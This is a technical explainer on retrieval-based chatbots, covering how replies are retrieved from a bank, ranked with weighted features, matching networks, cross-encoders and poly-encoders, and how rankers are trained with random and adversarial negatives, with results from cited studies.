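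### Tests on the whole bank

Many published tests of reply selection give the system about ten candidates, including the original human reply, so they skip the retriever. In a full-bank test, the system must find a reply in the whole bank.

Shi's team ran such a test with the 100,000 Douban replies. Lucene, which matched the message against the replies, put the original reply among its first 100 results for 1.1 percent of messages. A bi-encoder built on the pretrained transformer BERT did so for 8.1 percent, and the team's own model did so for 10.3 percent. An older bi-encoder, built on recurrent networks and trained from scratch, did so for 0.12 percent, about the same as the 0.1 percent expected from picking 100 replies at random. The quality of embedding search therefore depends on the model that makes the embeddings.

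Even the better ones tend to return sentences close in meaning to the message, which are not necessarily answers to it. Given the message "What are you doing", the BERT model returned the same question and several variations on it, while the top results from the team's model included "I am at work".

The percentages are also low because only one reply counts as correct, while a bank of 100,000 may hold dozens of suitable ones. To get around this, Lan, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Dense Retrieval for Dialogue Response Selection*, had eight annotators read the reply that each system chose for a set of Chinese conversations and score it from 1 to 5. A 3 meant an ordinary connection to the conversation and included safe, general replies that add nothing. A 5 meant an informative and accurate reply that fitted closely.

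Most of the rival systems first used a language model to expand the stored texts, much as in Penha and Hauff's method. They then fetched 200 candidates by word matching and passed them to a ranker. Lan's system, DR-BERT, fetches candidates with a bi-encoder and reorders them with two extra transformer layers. These layers add little time because they reuse the stored embeddings.

| Retriever | Ranker | Average score |
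|---|---|---|
| Expanded word matching | none | 2.12 |
| Expanded word matching | cross-encoder | 2.80 |
| Expanded word matching | DR-BERT | 2.96 |
| DR-BERT | DR-BERT | 3.15 |
| DR-BERT, with 0.67 million unpaired sentences added to the bank | DR-BERT | 3.20 |
| DR-BERT, with 3.75 million unpaired sentences added to the bank | DR-BERT | 3.24 |

The scores of 2.96 and 3.15 give the best comparison of the retrievers, because both systems used the same ranker. Switching from word matching to embeddings raised the score by about a fifth of a point, while adding a ranker to word matching raised it by at least two-thirds of a point. Once the unpaired sentences were in the bank, they supplied most of the replies the system chose (84 percent with the larger collection), but they raised the score by less than a tenth of a point. Such small gains are uncertain because the annotators agreed only moderately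 with one another. The best system scored only a little above the level of a safe, general reply.

Penha and Hauff compared the two kinds of retriever, without a ranker, on three collections of conversations in which one person seeks information from another. The figures below show how often the original reply was among the first ten results from the whole bank.

| Retriever | Stack Exchange sites | Microsoft support forum | Ubuntu chat |
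|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 29.9% | 17.7% | 7.0% |
| BM25 with predicted messages added to replies | 32.5% | 20.2% | 7.6% |
| Bi-encoder trained on web-search data | 14.3% | 15.7% | 5.0% |
| Bi-encoder trained on 1.17 billion varied text pairs | 34.1% | 33.9% | 9.7% |
| The same, trained further on each collection | 30.7% | 38.7% | 12.8% |

The bi-encoder trained only on web-search data did worse than plain BM25 on every collection. The one trained on far more varied data, including Reddit conversations, beat even the improved BM25 without training on the collections themselves, although its lead on the Stack Exchange sites was small. Its training data included other text from Stack Exchange, so the first column doesn't fully test how the model handles unfamiliar material. When Penha and Hauff skipped the broad training and trained a model directly on each collection, it beat BM25 only on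 the Microsoft forum.

A year later, Penha and Hauff (2023), in *Do the Findings of Document and Passage Retrieval Generalize*, used these experiments to check whether five established results from document search also hold for replies. Four did, some only under certain conditions. The exception was query expansion, in which the program adds words from the first results to the query and searches again. This helps with a two-word web search, but a conversation already contains plenty of words. In a sample of 60 contexts, expansion added relevant words to only 18 percent, and it made BM25 worse on all three collections.

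Word matching probably did better in these tests than it would on chitchat, since a question about an error message and its answer often share technical terms. But both Shi's team and Penha and Hauff matched words only against the replies. Matching against stored messages had added almost eight percentage points in the Weibo test, so the gap between embeddings and a well-built word search may be smaller than they reported.

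### What one embedding can't represent

More training data improves the embeddings, but their geometry still limits which replies can be retrieved together. Suppose each embedding has two numbers and a length of one, so that every reply is a point on a circle. The user's message is also a point on the circle, and the replies with the highest dot products are the closest to it. In order around the circle, the bank's replies are "Congratulations!", "About seven, I think", "Oh no, does it hurt?" and "Only when it's live". A user types, "We won, but I broke my wrist." The first and third replies both fit, but they can't be the two closest to any message, because the two closest replies are always neighbors on the circle.

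The builder could move the replies to make this pair neighbors, but that would separate another pair, because four replies form six pairs and only four of those can be neighbors on a circle. With a third number in each embedding, the replies can spread evenly over a sphere, and a suitably placed message can then retrieve any of the six pairs.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version of this. Take n texts with embeddings of length one and d numbers each. Suppose that for every possible set of k texts there is some query that scores each text in the set at least 2γ higher than each text outside it. Then

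C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k texts. The proof counts how many queries fit in the space. Two different sets need two different queries. Each set contains a text that the other lacks, and the two queries must rank those two texts in opposite orders by a margin of 2γ. This forces the queries to be at least 2γ apart. A ball of radius γ around each query therefore touches none of the others, and all the balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. The volume of a ball in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of its radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of the small balls can fit.

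With γ = 0.1 and a million texts, each embedding must have at least 12 numbers to retrieve every possible pair, 425 to retrieve every possible set of 100, and 3,296 to retrieve every possible set of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers, and large search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000.

Real models need more than these minimums. Weller's team tested a best case, in which a computer could set each embedding freely instead of deriving it from text. For pairs from 100 texts, the formula gives a minimum of four numbers per embedding, but the computer needed more than 18. Extending the trend from small experiments, the team estimated that embeddings of 768 numbers can cover all pairs from about 1.7 million texts.

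They also built a test called LIMIT, with 50,000 short texts about what various people like and simple questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct texts. The best embedding models struggled to place even 20 percent of the correct texts among their first 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect. *Latent Terms* (2026) reproduced both results.

The theorem can't be the whole explanation, because a reduced version of LIMIT with 46 texts fits into embeddings of 12 numbers, and models whose embeddings have thousands of numbers still failed on it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) likewise treats geometric capacity as only an upper limit on what these retrievers can do. The models fail well below that limit because they haven't learned to put the texts and questions in the right places in the embedding space.

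The theorem matters little for a chitchat bot, because it concerns retrieving every possible set exactly, and a chatbot sends one reply. The formula requires only six numbers per embedding to be able to put any one of a million replies first by the same margin. If fifty replies in the bank would suit a message and the retriever finds three, the ranker still has a good choice. Weller's team has no bound for searches that tolerate such omissions. The limit could matter more if only one or two stored replies had the combination of details a message needed, but even then the retriever would need to get just one of them onto a list of perhaps a hundred.

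The practical failures on LIMIT matter more, since a user who mentions a particular film or singer wants a reply about that one. Word matching handles names well but synonyms poorly. When Weller's team replaced words in the small version of LIMIT with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, while the score of one of the embedding models fell by 39 percent. A builder can run both word and embedding searches and give the ranker the combined list, much as Ji's team pooled the results of its three matchers in 2014. This requires a second search and gives the ranker a few more candidates to rank.

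## Ranking the candidates

The retriever returns perhaps a hundred candidates, most of them on topic but few of them good replies. Rankers differ mainly in how closely they compare each candidate with the context. A closer comparison usually leads to a better choice but takes longer.

### A weighted sum of clues

The ranker that Ji and colleagues built for Weibo adds up several measurements of how well a candidate fits the message:

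score(q, (p, r)) = Σᵢ ωᵢ Φᵢ(q, (p, r))

Here q is the user's message, r is the candidate, and p is the post the candidate originally answered. Each Φᵢ is a feature, a number that measures one kind of match, and ωᵢ is its weight. Some features are simple, such as the cosine similarity of q and r or the length of the longest run of characters they share. Others are the outputs of small trained models.

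The weights come from the human labels on the test comments. An algorithm called RankingSVM took pairs of comments, one suitable and one unsuitable, and searched for weights that give the suitable one the higher score. Suppose one comment scores 0.8 on shared characters and 0.1 on related meaning, while another scores 0.3 and 0.6. If both weights are 1, the comments tie at 0.9. If people labeled only the second suitable, the algorithm gives related meaning more weight.

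One of the trained features is the model of corresponding words that helped with the post about the sunset near Sicily. It comes from machine translation and estimates how likely each word w of the message is, given the words t of a comment:

P(w | r) = (1 − γ) P_ml(w | r) + γ Σₜ T(w | t) P_ml(t | r)

P_ml(t | r) is the share of the comment's words that are t. T(w | t) is the probability that t in one text corresponds to w in the other, which the team estimated from the pairs in the bank. The setting γ, here 0.5, divides the credit between exact matches and translations. If one word in a five-word comment is a synonym of w with T = 0.018, about the size of the reported values, it contributes 0.5 × 0.018 × 0.2 = 0.0018. Exact matching alone would give zero. The full feature does the same for the original post, with less weight, and multiplies the results for all the words in the message. It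 also mixes in each word's overall frequency, so one unmatched word doesn't reduce the product to zero. With this feature, a comment on the Sicily post saying that European nights aren't black after sunset rose from 22nd to third, although in Chinese it shares no words with the post.

The team also added the topic-word classifier and a small neural network that matches groups of related words. With all three additions, the share of posts with a suitable comment ranked first rose from 57.4 to 63.7 percent, or about 27 more of the 422 posts. Individually, the three added 3.1, 1.2 and 1.3 points. The combined gain of 6.3 points is slightly larger than the sum of these, so they probably corrected different mistakes.

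A weighted sum uses the same weights for every message, although a shared name matters a great deal in a chat about a museum and hardly at all after "how are you?" This ranker also scores each candidate against the latest message only, so it would not lower the score of "Put some ice on them tonight", even though the hiker in the toy example mentioned an ice pack two turns earlier.

### Matching the reply with every turn

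*Sequential Matching Network* (Wu et al., 2016) gives an example of what the earlier turns contribute. A chatbot announces a drum class in Shanghai. The user asks whether there are coaches, is told there are, and then asks, "Can I have a free first lesson?" The candidate "What lessons do you want?" fits that last message but makes no sense after the announcement. "Sure. Have you ever played drum before?" fits both. To choose the second reply, the ranker has to give weight to "drum" and ignore "Shanghai", which could shift the conversation to the city.

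Simply joining the earlier turns to the message makes the important words compete with all the others. The neural rankers of the time also condensed the context too early. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *A Sequential Matching Framework for Multi-turn Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots*, put several of them into one formula:

g(s, r) = m(h(f(u₁), …, f(uₙ)), f′(r))

The functions f and f′ turn each turn u and the reply r into numbers, h merges the turns, and m compares the result with the reply. The reply enters only at the last step, so the network has already discarded part of the context without any information about which part this reply depends on. The team's alternative brings the reply in at the start:

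g(s, r) = m(h(f(u₁, r), …, f(uₙ, r)))

The Sequential Matching Network does this in five steps for each candidate:

1. For every turn, it fills in a grid with a row for each word of the turn and a column for each word of the reply. Each cell holds the dot product of the two words' embeddings, so "drum" in the announcement and "drum" in the reply produce a high value.
2. It fills in a second grid that compares stretches of text. A recurrent network goes through each sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, and the cells compare these summaries instead of single words.
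3. A convolutional network slides a small window over both grids, keeps the strongest values, and condenses them into a list of 50 numbers that describes how the reply matches that turn.
4. A second recurrent network takes these lists in the order of the conversation. At each turn it computes gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much new evidence to add and how much old evidence to keep.
5. A final layer turns the accumulated evidence into the probability that the reply is suitable.

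In one Ubuntu support chat, a user asks how to unzip many files at once, and later turns include "okay how?" The correct reply recommends a command that extracts them all. A plot of the gates shows that nearly all the information from the first turn went into the running total, while the gates stayed almost closed for the less informative turns.

On the Ubuntu chats, where each test case has the original reply and nine random ones, the network ranked the original first 72.6 percent of the time, compared with 66.2 percent for the best earlier model. The team also built a harder test from Douban conversations. For each one, they retrieved ten candidates from 15 million Weibo pairs, and three people judged every candidate. The network's first choice was suitable in 39.7 percent of cases, up from 34.9 percent.

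When the team replaced the grids with a comparison of one vector for the turn and one for the reply, the Ubuntu score of a simpler version of the network fell from 72.3 to 66.1 percent. Replacing the second recurrent network with a plainer one lowered the score by less than a point. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing words early, and little from the gated accumulation. But the grids take considerable computation. With ten turns and 100 candidates, the network fills in 2,000 of them for each message.

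Three years later, Gu, Ling and Liu (2019), in *Interactive Matching Network for Multi-Turn Response Selection in Retrieval-Based Chatbots*, went back to treating the whole context as one text. Their network matches each word of the reply with the most relevant words anywhere in the context, and each word of the context with the most relevant words in the reply. It scored 79.4 percent on the Ubuntu chats and 43.3 on Douban. Wu's team had found that joining the turns hurt a grid-based matcher, but the problem was probably the matcher rather than the joining. Gu's team also changed the word embeddings, but in their own tests, removing the matching step hurt the score by far the most, lowering it from 77.1 to 61.3 percent on another version of the Ubuntu data.

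A little research on such rankers continues. In *A Multi-view Discourse Framework for Integrating Semantic and Syntactic Features*, Mehndiratta and Asawa (2025) used statistical correlation to find what consecutive turns have in common. They raised recall among the top ten results from 64 percent with their earlier method to 66 percent, but didn't compare the new method with any of the networks above.

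### The cross-encoder and the poly-encoder

A cross-encoder compares context and reply more closely than any of these networks. The program joins the context and one candidate into a single text and gives it to a transformer. In each layer of a transformer, every word's list of numbers becomes a weighted mix of the lists of all the words in the text, a process called attention. So from the first layer on, "ice" in the candidate can draw on "ice pack" in the hiker's earlier turn, and "them" can draw on "knees". In the version that Humeau and colleagues built, this happens 12 times. The model then takes the list at the first position, h₁, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights W to get the score:

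s(context, candidate) = h₁ · W

The bi-encoder, by contrast, fixed the embedding of the ice reply before the hiker typed anything.

The poly-encoder is a compromise that Humeau's team proposed. It stores one embedding per reply in advance, like a bi-encoder, but it represents the context by m vectors instead of one. Contexts are usually much longer than replies, so that is where the extra room is most useful. The first step makes the m vectors:

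yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ, where (wᵢ₁, …, wᵢN) = softmax(cᵢ · h₁, …, cᵢ · hN)

- hⱼ is the transformer's output for the j-th of the N word pieces in the context.
- cᵢ is a code, a list of numbers that starts out random and that training adjusts. There are m codes, and they stay the same for every conversation.
- The dot product cᵢ · hⱼ measures how strongly code i responds to word piece j.
- Softmax raises e to the power of each dot product and divides by the total, which gives positive weights wᵢⱼ that add up to 1.
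- yᵢ is the i-th context vector, a mix of the word pieces to which code i responds most.

All of this happens once per message. The second step happens once per candidate and blends the m vectors into one that suits that candidate:

y = Σᵢ vᵢ yᵢ, where (v₁, …, vₘ) = softmax(r · y₁, …, r · yₘ)

Here r is the candidate's stored embedding, and vᵢ is the weight of context vector i for this candidate. The score is the dot product y · r.

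The message "We won, but I broke my wrist" shows the benefit of using more than one context vector. Suppose the model has two, (2, 0) for the victory and (0, 2) for the wrist. In the reply bank, "Congratulations!" has the embedding (1, 0), "Oh no, does it hurt?" has (0, 1), and "About seven, I think" lies between them at (0.7, 0.7). A model with only one context vector might average the two and get (1, 1). The replies would then score 1, 1 and 1.4, so the user would get "About seven, I think".

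The poly-encoder computes a new blend of the context vectors for each reply. For "Congratulations!", the dot products with the two context vectors are 2 and 0, which softmax turns into weights of 0.88 and 0.12. The blend is (1.76, 0.24), so the score is 1.76. "Oh no, does it hurt?" also scores 1.76, with the weights swapped. For "About seven, I think", the dot products are equal, the blend is (1, 1), and the score stays at 1.4. Both good replies now score higher than this one. Real context vectors don't divide a message this neatly, and nobody assigns them topics.

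### Accuracy against speed

Humeau and colleagues compared the three designs on ConvAI2, a set of conversations in which each speaker plays a character described in a few sentences. The accuracy column gives R@1/20, the share of test cases in which the ranker puts the original reply first among 20 candidates. Times are in milliseconds on one graphics processor.

| Ranker | R@1/20 | 1,000 candidates | 100,000 candidates |
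|---|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 84.8% | 19 | 22 |
| Poly-encoder, 16 context vectors | 86.3% | 18 | 38 |
| Poly-encoder, 64 context vectors | 86.5% | 23 | 46 |
| Poly-encoder, 360 context vectors | 86.8% | 57 | 88 |
| Cross-encoder | 87.9% | 2,600 | 266,000 (extrapolated) |

The largest poly-encoder gains 2 of the 3.1 points that separate the bi-encoder from the cross-encoder. Most of that gain comes from the first 16 vectors. Increasing the number of vectors from 16 to 360 adds half a point and more than doubles the time.

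The cross-encoder takes 0.26 seconds to rank a short list of 100 candidates, which is fast enough for a text chat. Without a graphics processor, it took 21.7 seconds to rank 1,000 candidates, so even the short list would take about 2.2 seconds.

A poly-encoder with 360 vectors can score all 100,000 replies in 88 milliseconds, so a bank of that size needs no separate retriever that might miss a good reply. Larger banks are harder to handle because fast search indexes need one query vector that is the same for every reply, while a poly-encoder makes a new one for each. The builder of a larger bank has to choose between scoring thousands of candidates with a poly-encoder and scoring a hundred slightly more accurately with a cross-encoder. The figures above don't show which is better, because every ranker received the same 20 candidates.

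The gap between the encoders also depends on the data. On a set of Ubuntu support chats with 100 candidates per case, the bi-encoder scored 70.9 percent, the largest poly-encoder 71.4 and the cross-encoder 71.7. Those differences are no larger than the variation between training runs. On a bigger Ubuntu set with ten candidates per case, the poly-encoder scored 2.3 points higher than the bi-encoder and 0.6 points lower than the cross-encoder.

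The transformer's pretraining data mattered as much as the design. The scores in the table come from models pretrained on 174 million examples from Reddit. With BERT, which was pretrained on Wikipedia and books, the three designs scored 81.7, 83.7 and 84.8 percent on ConvAI2. Each score was 3.1 points lower, the same as the gap between the bi-encoder and the cross-encoder, so a bi-encoder pretrained on Reddit matched a cross-encoder pretrained on Wikipedia and books.

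### Ranking candidates side by side

All these rankers score each candidate separately, although a mediocre reply is worth sending when the rest are worse. *Self-attention Comparison Module for Boosting Performance on Retrieval-based Open-Domain Dialog Systems* (Lan, Mao and colleagues, 2020) adds a step that compares the candidates. The module combines each candidate's embedding with the context's and passes the results through a small transformer, in which the candidates attend to one another as words usually do. A gate then mixes the output with the candidate's original embedding. On three collections of Chinese conversations with ten candidates each, the step raised the share of correct first choices by more than three percentage points on average. With up to 300 candidates, it still improved most results but made some slightly worse.

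A large language model can also compare candidates side by side if the prompt lists them all. *Real-time short-response selection for spoken dialogue systems* (Ohnaka, Onishi and Yoshino, 2026) tests this on short spoken replies such as "I see" and "Um...". The system plays one of these while a generative model is still composing the main answer, so the selection has to be almost instant. The test cases came from a corpus of everyday Japanese conversation, and in each one the ranker had to pick the speaker's actual reply from about 180 different short replies.

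The language model was Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google. Its prompt held up to eight recent turns, worked examples and a numbered list of candidates. It chose the right text in 7.6 percent of cases, barely above the 6.4 percent expected from guessing, while an embedding ranker trained on the same corpus scored 15.7 percent. The language model tended to pick candidates near the beginning of the list, a bias that can't affect a ranker that scores each candidate separately. It was also slow, taking 0.72 seconds on a laptop to choose among 100 candidates and 57 seconds among 1,000. With 10,000 it ran out of memory. The embedding ranker needed less than a tenth of a millisecond to choose among 10,000, plus about nine milliseconds to process the audio.

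The test was hard for the language model, which was small, had no training on the task, and worked from transcripts, while the competing model used the sound of the voices. A much larger model would probably choose better, but it would be slower, and Ohnaka's team needed speed. An exact match is also a strict standard for short replies because, as the team points out, several replies can suit a question like "What do you think?"

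Language models trained as rankers do much better in related tasks. *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (Pandit et al., 2025) surveys the shift in document search from heuristics to large language models. In *LMEB* (2026), a benchmark for searching an AI system's stored memories, 13 rankers each reordered the same list of up to 100 memories retrieved by an embedding model. For memories of past dialogue, Qwen3-Reranker-8B, which has eight billion parameters, raised the score from 50.8 to 66.4. A ranker with 1.5 billion parameters reached 66.1, so most of the gain doesn't require a large model.

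The best ranker also depends on the material. In *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025), the ranker mxbai-rerank-large beat TWOLAR-Large by 69.5 to 67.6 on one web-search test but lost to it by 44.5 to 47.8 on DBPedia, a collection based on an encyclopedia. The best ranker for document search may therefore not be the best at choosing replies in casual conversation.

### Picking the reply to send

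The simplest rule is to send the candidate with the highest score, as Ji's, Wu's and Lan's systems do. The drawback is that the same context always gets the same reply, however good the ranker is, so a user who tells the bot about the same hike on two evenings will notice the repetition.

A builder can instead have the program draw at random from all the candidates that score above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and three replies to the hiker pass it, with scores of 0.78, 0.75 and 0.74. The program can favor better-scoring replies by giving each one a probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is the score and τ, the temperature, sets how much the differences count. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 41, 31 and 28 percent. The ice reply scores 0.41, so it can't be chosen. Without the threshold, every poor candidate would have a small chance, and with many such candidates the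 program could often choose a poor reply.

Because it chooses at random, the bot often sends the reply that the ranker scored second or third. This does little harm if the scores are close, since a gap of 0.03 may reflect only chance in training. It does more harm when one reply is much better than the rest, but a higher threshold or a lower temperature limits the damage.

Preventing repetition within one conversation needs a separate rule. The program keeps a list of the replies it has sent and skips any candidate already on it. Exact comparison would still allow "Oh no, how far did you go?" after "Oh no, how far did you get?", so a stricter version also skips candidates whose stored embeddings are very close to that of a reply already sent. Short answers need an exemption, because people say "yes" or "thanks" several times in a conversation. Comparing candidates with the user's messages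 in the same way can also stop the bot from echoing the user, which is a risk with embedding search.

### When no candidate is good

In the Douban test that Wu and colleagues built, only 667 of the 1,000 conversations had a suitable reply among the ten candidates, so even a perfect ranker could not have found one in the rest. The 39.7 percent success rate applies only to those 667 conversations. Across all 1,000, the bot would have sent a suitable reply about 26 percent of the time.

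Refusing any candidate below a minimum score makes sense only if a score means the same thing in every conversation. The training of the cross-encoder and its relatives doesn't ensure this. Humeau's team trained them to give the original reply a larger softmax share than the other candidates. Adding 5 to every candidate's score leaves those shares unchanged, so training can't teach the model whether a 3 is high or low. Wu's network, which learned to label each pair as suitable or unsuitable, at least outputs a probability.

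In *None of the Above*, Feng, Mehri and colleagues (2020) tested three ways for a ranker to decline to reply. They used Ubuntu support chats with ten candidates each, removed the original reply from half the test cases, and scored the candidates with a bi-encoder built on recurrent networks. The first method adds a "none of the above" entry to the candidates and declines if that entry scores highest. The second declines if the best score falls below a threshold. The third passes all the scores to a logistic regression, a small classifier that applies a learned weight to each score and outputs the probability that the correct reply is among the candidates.

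They measured success with F1, which combines how often a decision is right with how many of the relevant cases it catches, and averaged it over the cases with and without a correct reply. The special entry reached 60.1 out of 100 and the threshold 64.2. The classifier reached 80.5 using the same scores as the threshold method, and 87.8 when it also received the special entry's score. It also rejected fewer good replies than the threshold did. When the original reply was available, the bot chose it 62.8 percent of the time with the classifier and 50.1 percent with the threshold. Training the ranker on suitable-or-unsuitable labels, as Wu's team did, didn't improve the threshold's result, which was then only 61.2.

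Raw scores worked better than softmax shares because, with any ranker, softmax can make a bad candidate look like a confident choice. For example, three bad candidates with scores of −5, −9 and −9 get shares of 96, 2 and 2 percent.

There is reason to be cautious about the classifier's large lead. A logistic regression gives each position in its input its own weight. If the scores arrive in random order, their positions carry no information, and the classifier can do no better than compare the total with a threshold. That is unlikely to beat looking at the best score by so much, so some order in the scores must have helped. If they ran from highest to lowest, the classifier could use the gap between the best and the second best, and a chatbot could do the same. If the correct reply always stood in the same place in the list, the classifier could learn to look there, but a chatbot would have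 no such clue. Feng and colleagues describe the input only as the scores of all the candidates, so the figure of 87.8 may be too optimistic for a working system.

When no candidate is good enough, Smart Reply could show nothing, but a chatbot user expects an answer. A customer-service bot can pass the conversation to a person. A chitchat bot can ask the user to say more, change the subject or send a generic reply.

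Newer systems use a generative model when no prewritten reply fits. *A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (2022) describes a voice assistant in which hand-written rules choose a templated reply on popular topics such as films and music. Almost half the time, no template applies and the assistant uses a reply from a neural generator.

The system in *Proactive User Information Acquisition via Chats on User-Favored Topics* (2025) arranges its fallbacks in tiers. It tries to learn something specific about the user while chatting about topics the user likes. A language model judges the candidates that would pursue this goal directly, and the system sends the best one that doesn't seem abrupt. If they all seem abrupt, it tries candidates that lead up to the goal, then an ordinary reply, and finally a "safe candidate". A purely retrieval-based bot could use the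 same tiers with stored replies, but it would often reach the last one. If its bank covered conversations no better than the one in the Douban test, it would send a fallback on one turn in three, even with a flawless refusal rule.

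## Training and testing the ranker

A ranker learns from recorded conversations, which contain the reply someone gave in each context but no examples of wrong replies. Training needs both, so the builder has to add wrong replies, called negatives. The choice of negatives largely determines what the ranker learns to detect.

### The training loss

Humeau and colleagues trained the bi-encoder, the poly-encoder and the cross-encoder with the same loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. For one context, the model scores the original reply and the negatives, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the original reply's probability:

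L = −ln( e^(s₁) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ) )

Here s₁ is the score of the original reply, and the sum runs over all the replies, including the original. If the original reply had a probability of 1, the loss would be zero.

Suppose a ranker is training on the conversation with the hiker. One reply is the original, and the other three come from other people's conversations:

| Reply | Score | e^score | Probability | Push from training |
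|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh no, how far did you get? (original) | 4 | 54.6 | 0.70 | up, 0.30 |
| Ouch, can you still walk? | 3 | 20.1 | 0.26 | down, 0.26 |
| About seven, I think | 1 | 2.7 | 0.03 | down, 0.03 |
| Only when it's live | 0 | 1.0 | 0.01 | down, 0.01 |

The original reply has a probability of 0.70, so the loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. Training changes the model's weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The downward push on each negative's score equals that reply's probability, and the upward push on the original's score equals 1 minus its probability. Training therefore concentrates on the negatives that score highest.

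Pushing down a high-scoring negative makes sense when it really is a mistake. But "Ouch, can you still walk?" would be a good answer to the hiker, and it counts as wrong only because someone typed it to another person. The loss penalizes this false negative as if it were a real mistake, and as the ranker gets better at recognizing good replies, training pushes false negatives down harder.

### Borrowing negatives from the batch

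A bi-encoder trains on a batch of many conversations at once, so each context can use the other conversations' replies as negatives with little extra computation. With 512 conversations in a batch, the model computes 512 context embeddings and 512 reply embeddings, then takes the dot product of every context with every reply to get 262,144 scores. Each context is scored against its own reply and 511 negatives, but the model embeds each reply only once.

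Humeau and colleagues tested how much the extra negatives help a bi-encoder that started from BERT. The scores are R@1/20 on the ConvAI2 validation data, averaged over five training runs.

| Negatives per context | R@1/20 |
|---|---|
| 31 | 81.0% |
| 63 | 81.7% |
| 127 | 82.3% |
| 255 | 83.0% |
| 511 | 83.3% |

Each doubling adds between 0.3 and 0.7 points. A likely reason is that a bigger batch more often contains a negative that is hard to reject. But the batch size grew along with the number of negatives, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

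A cross-encoder can't reuse computation across a batch in this way, so Humeau's team trained it on batches of only 16 conversations. Each context had 15 random negatives on the Ubuntu data and the 19 supplied with ConvAI2. The cross-encoder still beat the bi-encoder, so its closer comparison of context and reply outweighed having fewer negatives, but it took 9.4 hours to train on ConvAI2, compared with two for the bi-encoder.

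### Why random negatives teach topic

Replies from the rest of the batch are effectively random, so most are about something else. *Learning to Detect Relevant Contexts and Knowledge for Response Selection* (Hua, Feng and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a conference in 2020) gives an example from Persona-Chat, the collection behind ConvAI2. A father who loves horror films says he has started letting his son, who is in junior high, watch them too. The original reply is "i work in the movies as well." The negative is "that is great! are you going to college ?" A ranker could pick the original reply just because it mentions movies, which the father has been talking about.

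If most training examples are like this, a ranker that only measures whether the reply is on topic will have a low loss, and training gives it little reason to learn anything else. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, looked through the output of retrieval and generative systems for replies that were on topic and still wrong. These are some of the kinds they found:

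| Context | Reply | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| What are you going to do on Monday? | Yesterday, I celebrated my daughter's wedding anniversary. | Wrong time |
| What starting salary would you expect here? | If you work overtime, I will pay you extra salary. | Wrong speaker |
| I can't find the paper clips. | Ok, great work. | Wrong kind of response |
| I am so happy that you are doing okay. | My friend is always happy. | Wrong person |

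In a working chatbot, the retriever has already removed most of the off-topic replies, so the ranker has to choose among candidates like those in the table. Training on random negatives gives it almost no practice at that.

Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested for this weakness in *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?* In each test case from the Ubuntu support chats, they replaced one of the nine random replies with a turn copied from the conversation itself, which is on topic but almost never makes sense as the next turn. They tested two kinds of transformer, BERT and ELECTRA, each with and without extra pretraining on the Ubuntu chats. On average, the four rankers put the original reply first in 84.2 percent of the ordinary cases but only 25.9 percent of the altered ones. BERT without the extra pretraining fell from 82.0 to 19.9 percent. Scores on the altered cases tended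 to get worse as training went on, which suggests that the rankers were relying more and more on topic.

A builder could block exact copies with a rule, so a real chatbot would have less trouble than the collapse suggests. But embedding search often returns close variations of the user's message, as it did for "What are you doing", and a ranker with this bias would favor them.

### Teaching order as well as topic

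Whang's team tried to correct the bias by training the ranker on three extra tasks alongside the usual one of picking replies. The extra tasks needed no human labels, and each started from five consecutive turns of a real conversation.

- Insertion: the program takes one turn out, and the model has to find the place where it belongs.
- Deletion: the program slips in a turn from another conversation, and the model has to find the intruder.
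- Search: the program shuffles all the turns except the last, and the model has to find the one that came just before it.

Training with all three exercises raised the rankers' average from 25.9 to 37.7 percent on the altered test and from 84.2 to 86.2 percent on the ordinary test. On the altered test, they still chose a copied turn or a random reply more than 60 percent of the time.

The team also tried the exercises separately on an ELECTRA ranker that scored 82.6 percent on the ordinary test without them. Deletion alone raised this to 84.8 percent, insertion to 83.6 and search to 83.4. Deletion may have helped most because it resembles the test, whose wrong replies also come from other conversations. Insertion and search are better suited to teaching order, which matters little on the ordinary test. The team reports separate results only for the ordinary test, so it is unclear which exercise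 helped most against copied turns.

### Writing negatives that are harder to reject

A more direct remedy is to train on wrong replies that are on topic. Gupta and colleagues generated them in two ways. In the first, a program blanks out parts of a suitable sentence, and a language model fills the gaps as if the sentence belonged to a different conversation. If the question is "Did you enjoy your stay at our hotel?", the model might turn "I enjoyed a lot at the hotel" into a sentence about enjoying a marriage. The second method gives a generative model a random conversation and keywords from the real one. When someone asks how long it took to get a license, the model might produce "We will bring our license and documents."

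To measure the effect, the team used DailyDialog++, a collection of everyday conversations in which each context has five accepted replies, five random negatives and five adversarial ones. Crowd workers wrote the adversarial replies to be on topic but wrong. The team trained poly-encoders with different negatives and then tested how often they put one accepted reply ahead of five wrong ones:

| Training negatives | Random wrong replies | Adversarial wrong replies |
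|---|---|---|
| Random only | 84.9% | 68.4% |
| Random and gap-filled | 82.1% | 75.8% |
| Random and keyword-generated | 82.8% | 78.8% |
| Random and human-written | 83.1% | 84.7% |

Training with any kind of hard negative lowered the ranker's score on the easy test by two or three points and raised its score on the hard test by much more. A builder who looked only at the easy test would pick the ranker that works worst in actual use. Training on human-written negatives gives a ranker an advantage on the hard test, because the same kind of workers wrote the test replies under the same instructions.

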